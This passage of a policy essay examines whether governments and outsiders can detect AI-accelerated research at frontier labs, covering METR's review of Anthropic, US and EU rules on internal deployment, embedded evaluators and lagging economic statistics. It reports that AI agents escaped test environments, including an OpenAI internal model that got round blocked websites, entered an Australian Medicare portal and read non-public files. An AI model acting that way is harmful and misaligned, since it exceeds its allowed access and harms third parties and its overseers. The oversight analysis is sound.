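Before METR's report, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that the company had made one large advance and then returned to its old pace. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend, within the margin of error. Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to human research and said AI had helped little.

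However, Opus 4.7 was a weak test of the new pace because it was less capable than Mythos Preview. A slowdown at the frontier would have shown up in the next model to beat Mythos Preview.

Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to its earlier scores over time and another to its later scores, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines this method. With few models, a single jump can produce the same result as a lasting change of pace. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an index that normally rises by 14 points a year. It compares a single seven-point jump in month 6 with a pace that doubles at the start.

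| Month | Points gained with a single jump | Points gained at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 17.5 | 21 |
| 12 | 21 | 28 |

An outsider whose only new score comes from month 6 cannot tell which case is true, but the company can because it also scores its internal models in months 9 and 12.

METR had scores like those later ones. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models rule out the view that the step at Mythos was the only change. Their scores raised the estimated speedup only from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier Haiku model, to about 1.9, a small increase compared with the margin of error. The later scores mattered more because they made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump, and only a lasting change could compound.

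### What else could explain the increase?

The speedup is measured against Anthropic's progress before late 2025, which was rather slow, so a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. When METR included every developer's models, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, and in that case 1.4 may be closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could distort the combined trend, and in that case 1.9 may be the better estimate of Anthropic's own acceleration.

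Alternatively, Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while by adopting methods they have already proved. In that case, Anthropic's growth rate would be higher than that of the whole field.

The index itself is another source of doubt. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the variants fitted the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis's objection that a point on a capability index may not always mean the same amount of progress also applies here. Most of the benchmarks behind the AECI are increasingly saturated and internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot rerun them.

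METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although Redwood Research had expected a large increase in training compute to speed up progress in 2026. Hiring is a more plausible cause, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try many more ideas. Both could be right, since new staff can do more if AI takes over the setup.

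### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

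Estimates of algorithmic progress would help outsiders judge whether one developer's private advantage is growing, which would be one of the best ways to tell a weapon-like world from a general-purpose one. The redactions are slight evidence that Anthropic knows something its rivals don't, but they hardly help to distinguish the two worlds, because any company would protect commercially useful methods, whether they gave it a week's lead or a year's.

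Even complete access might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

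### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare the version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) published in August with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

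The public statement may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two, but its readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), published the same day, reported to investors that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

The factor of two mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic regards this as an early warning of compounding progress equivalent to scaling up AI by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

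METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review was published on November 5, just over 16 weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made as much progress in those weeks as it previously made in more than seven months.

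Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. This is uncertain because METR measured the speedup against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had improved faster earlier, a doubling since 2025 might not be enough to cross the threshold.

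### Forecasters change their minds within five days

METR's report surprised some of the people who follow AI progress most closely. On November 10, the AI Futures Project published forecasts that Lifland and colleagues had revised largely because of the report. They now estimated that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large in November 2026.

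Their main forecast is about when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

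They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of AI that can replace the best human researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

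The project's August forecast relied on task lengths, company revenue and staff uplift, which gave similar dates. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all three could fail to show the same hidden acceleration.

But the revised dates depend heavily on METR's middle estimate. A speedup of 1.2 from AI, also within METR's range, would have been much less surprising. When the forecasters also assumed a speedup of 1.2 in May, the full model gave later dates than the table shows. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, and they couldn't determine why their earlier model had failed.

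Mowshowitz argues that much of the surprise was avoidable. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, and it later gave the figure of about 1.7 with a Haiku model. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If Mowshowitz is right, the warning was public, but many people didn't believe Anthropic. METR then made the warning credible by checking Anthropic's data.

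That would shorten the warning gap without closing it. Outsiders would need to take company estimates more seriously, but they would still depend on the company to publish them, and a carefully worded statement can reveal little, as the August report shows.

### The skeptical reading

Skeptics can accept nearly everything METR measured and still doubt that Anthropic has a large hidden advantage. Its unreleased models are the next in a series, most of which it releases. If Anthropic works twice as fast but releases its models after two months, it is only two months ahead of its public models, or four months of progress at the earlier pace. The documented difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5 on the general index was even smaller.

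The measurements also come from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work. There is reason for caution, because models with record index scores fell short when Epoch tried them on its own staff's tasks.

Employees' impressions are weaker evidence than the index. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff report comes from informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. Overall progress could therefore only double even if individuals get a 12-fold uplift, so the doubling is the better guide to how fast Anthropic's advantage could grow.

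Lorica accepts these limits and still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. This is the strongest reply to the skeptics, but it depends on redacted evidence and concerns a single company. METR's assessment doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have sped up by as much. If they have, faster progress may not have widened anyone's lead.

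Later releases will let outsiders check part of the evidence. Once a model that METR saw in private becomes public, Epoch can score it, and analysts can compare the result with the trend METR reported. They will not be able to do this for Model 2 unless Anthropic changes its plans and releases it.

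## What can governments see inside the leading AI companies?

Governments have legal powers and private contacts that other outsiders lack, so they might learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 even if the company never releases it. Their main sources are two US state laws, European Union (EU) law, voluntary testing agreements, securities filings, evaluators who work inside the companies, and whistleblowers.

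Lawmakers and companies designed most of these sources to prevent accidents and misuse, not to show whether one developer's unreleased models are pulling ahead of its rivals'.

### A federal reporting duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to share the results of their safety tests. The duty began with training, so it covered models that a company never intended to release. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

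Congress had passed no replacement by early December 2026, and most of what remains at the federal level is voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies offer it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

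The proposals in Congress differ in how much they would let the government see. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing another AI bill in April 2026. In October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which would override some state laws. The company said it would rewrite that part.

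State laws now contain the main US legal duties to report on internal models, but they also face pressure from the White House. The law firm DWT's analysis, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### What California and New York require

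California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold.

These companies must assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model and send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's analysis says they must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report of combined, anonymized information on safety incidents. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government but doesn't have to.

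The law defines catastrophic risk by the harm an incident could cause, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore truthfully report a low risk even if an internal model gave it a large lead over its rivals. The office would learn about the lead only if the company had treated it as a source of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, is closer to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules.

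The two laws still differ in ways that affect what each state learns. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will keep a register of developers, which California lacks. California protects certain whistleblowers and requires companies to give them an anonymous internal channel, but New York's act has no equivalent.

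### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, AIREA and the EU's rules as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps through which a model used only inside the company that developed it could escape oversight.

One problem is that California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it releases a frontier model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could put thousands of copies of a model to work on its own research and still describe this as testing. AIREA bans developers from deploying models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would never apply to a model used only inside it.

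The second gap is that regulators assess a system at fixed points while the company keeps changing it. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January. The company fine-tunes it daily through February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company has not had to report anything, because it decides which changes are large enough to report and has judged each one minor.

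The next quarterly summary might mention the change, but if time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by 78% between one summary and the next.

The third gap is that only the company knows which models it has. AIREA would let officials demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years, in breach of the act, and be caught only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model. New York's register will show officials which companies to question, but it won't identify the models those companies have.

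New York's new office could narrow the first two gaps by defining "extensively" and listing the changes that a company must report. The third is harder to close because both states ask for summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither has its own means of checking them. Governments could choose to require more, as they do in other industries. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

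### Does EU law cover testing inside a company?

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that details these duties. Signatories must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

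The Commission receives much less information about internal models than about public ones. When a company places a model on the EU market, it must submit a detailed report that includes test results and describes what the model can do. For a model the company uses only internally, the Commission mainly sees the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

Whether the act covers internal models at all is in dispute, and the answer depends on how two exemptions fit with the rest of the text:

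- Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that happen before a company puts a system on the market or into service.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, think both exemptions are narrow. Under the act, a company also puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use". On their reading, once staff rely on a model for their work, the testing phase is over and Article 2(8) no longer exempts the model. They think Article 2(6) exempts systems built for science, such as models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study them, but not systems that speed up the development of a commercial product.

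Other lawyers disagree. The question became urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covered such testing. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

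Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test lost its exemption when the agent escaped to the open internet. The companies could reply that the escape was an accident, not a real-world test. A ruling for either side could still leave open whether the act covers a model that speeds up its developer's research and is used only inside the company.

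### Tests that companies can decline

Government institutes can examine a model directly when its developer agrees. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators. It also said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

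Testing early versions is valuable because it shows governments what a company has built before its customers can use it. But these tests are usually done to prepare for a release, so a company has less reason to submit a model it doesn't plan to release. The institutes also test what a model can do, such as find software vulnerabilities, but not how much faster the company's own research has become. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer published an article titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

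METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a private pilot that went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes, but an evaluator with the same access could also compare the models' abilities and estimate the leader's advantage. The pilot therefore shows that four competitors can agree to the kind of access this comparison needs. It covered only one month, and METR is a nonprofit, not a government body.

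### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before autumn 2026, METR learned about Anthropic's research mostly from documents. For its review of the company's February risk report, METR had a version with five passages that the public didn't see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. What followed at the two companies was quite different:

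| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with a workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Models, records and staff needed for an agreed topic |
| Size and length | Six people | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Topic | Assessment of the company's risks | Alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring |
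| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentions the workspace and equipment, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) mentions the lack of a veto.

OpenAI gave each group its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them during training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

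Critics doubt that this fulfills Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the terms fell short. By December 4, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

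Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This condition would particularly limit what outsiders learn about the pace of research. METR relied partly on such conversations at Anthropic. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers when missing evidence weakens its conclusions.

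For the warning gap, what assessors study matters even more than their terms of access. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to measure how much AI has sped up the company's research or how far ahead its unreleased models are. Even if all four publish everything they find, governments will have no estimate for OpenAI comparable to METR's for Anthropic, so they won't know whether one company is pulling ahead of the others or several are speeding up together.

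Evaluators also have no power to act on what they see. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese article based on CNBC's coverage, reports that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. It quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean and expert on bank supervision, who replied that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, whereas evaluators can only investigate and report. She added that if AI companies choose the evaluators and limit what they see, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

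Funding raises a similar doubt about independence. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

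### How late does the news arrive?

An incident in Australia makes it possible to measure the delay. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. When websites blocked the model, it found a way into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The model read non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. Investigators have found no sign that it reached personal information.

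Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell his government and had then sent an email to a public mailbox. Documents released to parliament in November fill in most of the timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

| Step | Dates in Australia | Days |
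|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record to the email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to September 19 | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | September 19 to September 24 | 5 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 but may have discovered it somewhat earlier, which would make the first delay shorter and the second longer. If it discovered the breach on August 12, more than half of the 97 days passed before the company knew what its agent had done. It found out only through a later review of billions of agent runs.

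Even a strict reporting law would have left a long delay, because deadlines normally start when the company discovers the incident. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from August 12, Australia would have heard 57 days after the breach instead of 83. But neither New York's law nor California's would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, and California's might not have covered this breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic harm.

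During the government's own nine days, the email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and cybersecurity staff then spent several days confirming that the vulnerability was real. A warning about a rival's AI program would be harder to confirm than a website vulnerability, and officials would have more reason to argue about it.

The other dated case concerns the pace of AI research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

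If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR thought plausible, the public learned about it 118 days late. If Anthropic crossed it only when its expectations changed in the autumn, the delay was much shorter. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the company decides when it expects a doubling.

Securities law gives companies a strong reason to be accurate, since investors can sue over misleading statements. But it requires them to disclose what matters to investors, which may not be what matters to a defense ministry. A company that doesn't sell securities to the public files nothing comparable. At a conglomerate such as Google's parent, Alphabet, faster AI research might not be important enough to the whole business to require separate disclosure.

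Anthropic's statement is also weaker evidence of a weapon-like world than it sounds, because its rivals may be speeding up just as much.

Whistleblowers could alert governments sooner, since an employee may notice a jump in a model's abilities on the day it happens. But California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees the company pulling ahead of its rivals may fall outside that group, and may also have nothing unlawful to report.

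| Source | What it reveals | To whom | How soon | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; critical incidents | A state office, in confidence | About every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | Covered, but "extensive" use is undefined |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a register of developers | A state office | About every 3 months; incidents within 72 hours | Covered, with the same ambiguity |
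| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Safety frameworks; serious incidents; detailed reports on models that reach the market | European Commission | Detailed reports come with market release | Partly covered; scope disputed |
| CAISI and AISI agreements, voluntary | Abilities of the models that companies submit | The two institutes; some results become public | Often before release | Only if the company offers the model |
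| Securities filings | Risks and finances that matter to investors | Everyone | When the company files | Occasionally, in general terms |
| Embedded evaluators, voluntary | Internal models, records and staff accounts on agreed topics | The evaluators; the public sees a redacted version | Weeks to months | Covered |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee notices and chooses to report | Regulators or the public | Unpredictable | Possible |

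### Do intelligence agencies know more?

Some governments probably know more than the public record shows. Officials talk to company leaders in private. Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy AI systems and can ask their suppliers what is coming next. Albanese said that details of the Medicare breach would stay confidential if they involved national security.

But the timeline he gave suggests that Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about the breach from Services Australia, which runs the portal, five days after OpenAI's email. If the agency or its American partners knew earlier, they apparently did not warn the department whose server was at risk. This is weak evidence, because an agency with a secret source might stay silent to protect it. US agencies also face legal limits on spying on American companies, so they may depend on what those companies volunteer.

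A rival state faces no such limits under its own law, but it has no right to the confidential reports. Without spies, it is limited to released models, published research, redacted assessments and securities filings, but with them it may see more than the US government does. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this kind of espionage relatively easy, and US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stolen files can still mislead, since a plan for a training run doesn't show how well the model turned out.

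The US government has the same difficulty with Chinese developers. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, Transformer reported. That estimate was the company's own and did not cover models it had not released.

The companies are secretive partly because they fear theft. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as its computing power and training methods, are commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

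These reasons are stronger for withholding details from the public than from governments, which already protect secrets about weapons and banks. Still, every additional copy of a report can be stolen, and a state office that usually handles earthquakes and wildfires may not be ready to defend it against a foreign intelligence service. Competition can also weaken the companies' own security. Kwon and Casper argue that strict protection costs money and slows work, so a company in a race may leave its best internal model poorly guarded. A foreign government could then learn about the model before the company's own government does.

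## Would economic statistics register the change in time?

Governments that can't see inside AI companies can still watch the economy. If AI were about to upset the balance of power, it might first raise output and productivity, or put people out of work. According to the fourth premise of the argument for a warning gap, watching for these changes wouldn't help, because economic statistics measure diffusion, which takes time in both the weapon-like and the general-purpose world.

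Narayanan pairs each stage in a technology's spread with the evidence that suits it: benchmarks for a model's capabilities, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, when organizations adapt. Economic indicators would therefore be the last to show the change, even if statisticians could measure the economy perfectly and publish the results immediately.

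### Four delays

In the US, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment and productivity, or output per hour of work. A change in the economy passes through four delays before it becomes a dependable figure:

1. The period has to end. GDP and productivity figures cover three months, so a change that starts in the third month hardly affects the quarter's average.
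2. The agency collects data and publishes a first estimate.
3. It revises that estimate as late data arrive.
4. It checks the result against more complete records. For employment, this is the *benchmark revision*.

| | GDP, July–September 2026 | Productivity, July–September 2026 | Jobs on payrolls, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | October 29 | November 5 | December 4 |
| Early revisions | November 25 and December 23 | Early December and early February | January and February |
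| Fuller revision | September 2027 | Follows later changes to GDP and hours worked | About February 2028 |

BEA also makes a comprehensive update about every five years, adding new methods and the most detailed data (BEA, 2026). The benchmark revision for jobs relies on unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all workers. According to *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (Berger, 2026), BLS will apply the final benchmark for March 2026 in early February 2027. November 2026 belongs to the next benchmark year, so the revision for that month should come a year later.

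Suppose AI began to raise growth on October 1, 2026. BEA's *Release Schedule* puts the first GDP estimate for that quarter on January 28, 2027, almost four months later. Releases can also be delayed. BEA canceled its first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, due on October 30, and Bloomberg's *US Economy Grows at Fastest Pace in Years With 4.3% GDP Gain* (2025) reported the figure only on December 23. The government shutdown that autumn also delayed the October jobs data, which BLS published only in December, with the November figures, according to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst*.

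### Revisions as large as the signal

The first estimate often changes a lot. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists the successive estimates for the past year, all at annual rates:

| Quarter | First | Second | Third | Latest in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
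| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | Due December 23 | 4.3% |

These changes are fairly typical. Between 2000 and 2024, the first and third estimates differed by half a percentage point on average, though the difference has shrunk since 2014. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) puts the average difference between the first estimate and the latest one at 1.2 to 1.3 points. Early estimates correctly show whether growth is above, near or below its trend about 78% of the time, so a government watching for an acceleration would misread growth in roughly one of every five quarters.

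The first employment estimates are based on incomplete survey responses. In 2024, about 60% of surveyed employers responded in time for the first estimate and 91% in time for the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. The benchmark then corrects errors that late responses can't fix, such as missed job losses at companies that closed and never replied. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker 2026) reports that BLS removed 598,000 jobs from the count for March 2024 and 898,000 from the count for March 2025, and that the preliminary correction for March 2026 is only 79,000.

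These corrections also change past productivity figures. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged. Because productivity is output per hour, this raised average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Some of the productivity growth from spring 2024 therefore appeared in the official figures almost two years late.

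Large revisions can also undermine trust in the agencies, and a government that distrusts its own statistics is less likely to act on them. After BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, President Trump called the first figure "fake" and said the error was deliberate. He offered no evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

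### What the figures leave out

Some of AI's effects might never appear in the statistics. Suppose a household used to pay a lawyer $300 to check a contract and now asks a chatbot it already subscribes to for $20 a month. The household is better off, but its spending has fallen by $300. Measured output falls too, unless statisticians count the chatbot's answer as the same service at a lower price.

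Improvements in quality cause a similar problem. If a subscription stays at $20 while the model behind it becomes twice as useful, real output should rise, but the statistics will show this only if the price index counts the improvement as a price cut. The autumn GDP revision shows how much measured growth can depend on such judgments. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, and IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that the main cause was new data on software prices.

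Then there is investment that leaves nothing to count. Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and reorganize data. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this distorts the figures, first downward and then upward. An invented company illustrates the mechanism:

1. It has 100 workers, who make 100 units a year.
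2. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although those ten workers are building something valuable.
3. The redesign succeeds, the ten return to production, and the 100 workers now make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15 units per worker.

The true gain is 15%, but official figures would have shown a decline while the company prepared for it and an exaggerated boom afterwards. For the US, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the hidden investment that came with computer hardware and software would raise the level of total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

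Weak productivity growth is hard to interpret because of the J-curve. It may mean that AI is of little use, or that companies are in the second step. A general-purpose world would go through that step by definition, and a weapon-like world might too.

AI research inside a single company is even harder to see. Nobody buys the research a company does for itself, so statisticians generally value it at cost. If a developer spends $10 billion on salaries and computing, the accounts show about $10 billion of research, even if AI has doubled the number of discoveries the money produces. The gain appears only when the company sells a better product. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, may never earn any revenue of its own, even if it greatly speeds up work on the next model. The statistics are therefore weakest at measuring the route to power that Hendrycks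 and his co-authors discuss at greatest length.

### How long would a rise in growth take to show?

Growth varies from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to AI, such as inventories, trade and the weather. If σ is the usual size of this variation (the standard deviation), the average of n quarters has a typical error of σ/√n. By a common rule of thumb, a rise in growth of δ points stands out once it is at least twice that error:

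δ ≥ 2σ/√n, so n = (2σ/δ)²

BEA's estimates and the seven quarters charted by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* give a σ of about 1.8 points. The table uses that value and rounds up to whole quarters. The rule is lenient because a real rise of δ points has only an even chance of passing the test after n quarters. An analyst has to wait about twice as long for an 80% chance.

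| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed, by the formula | Quarters for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 52 | 105 |
| 1 point | 13 | 27 |
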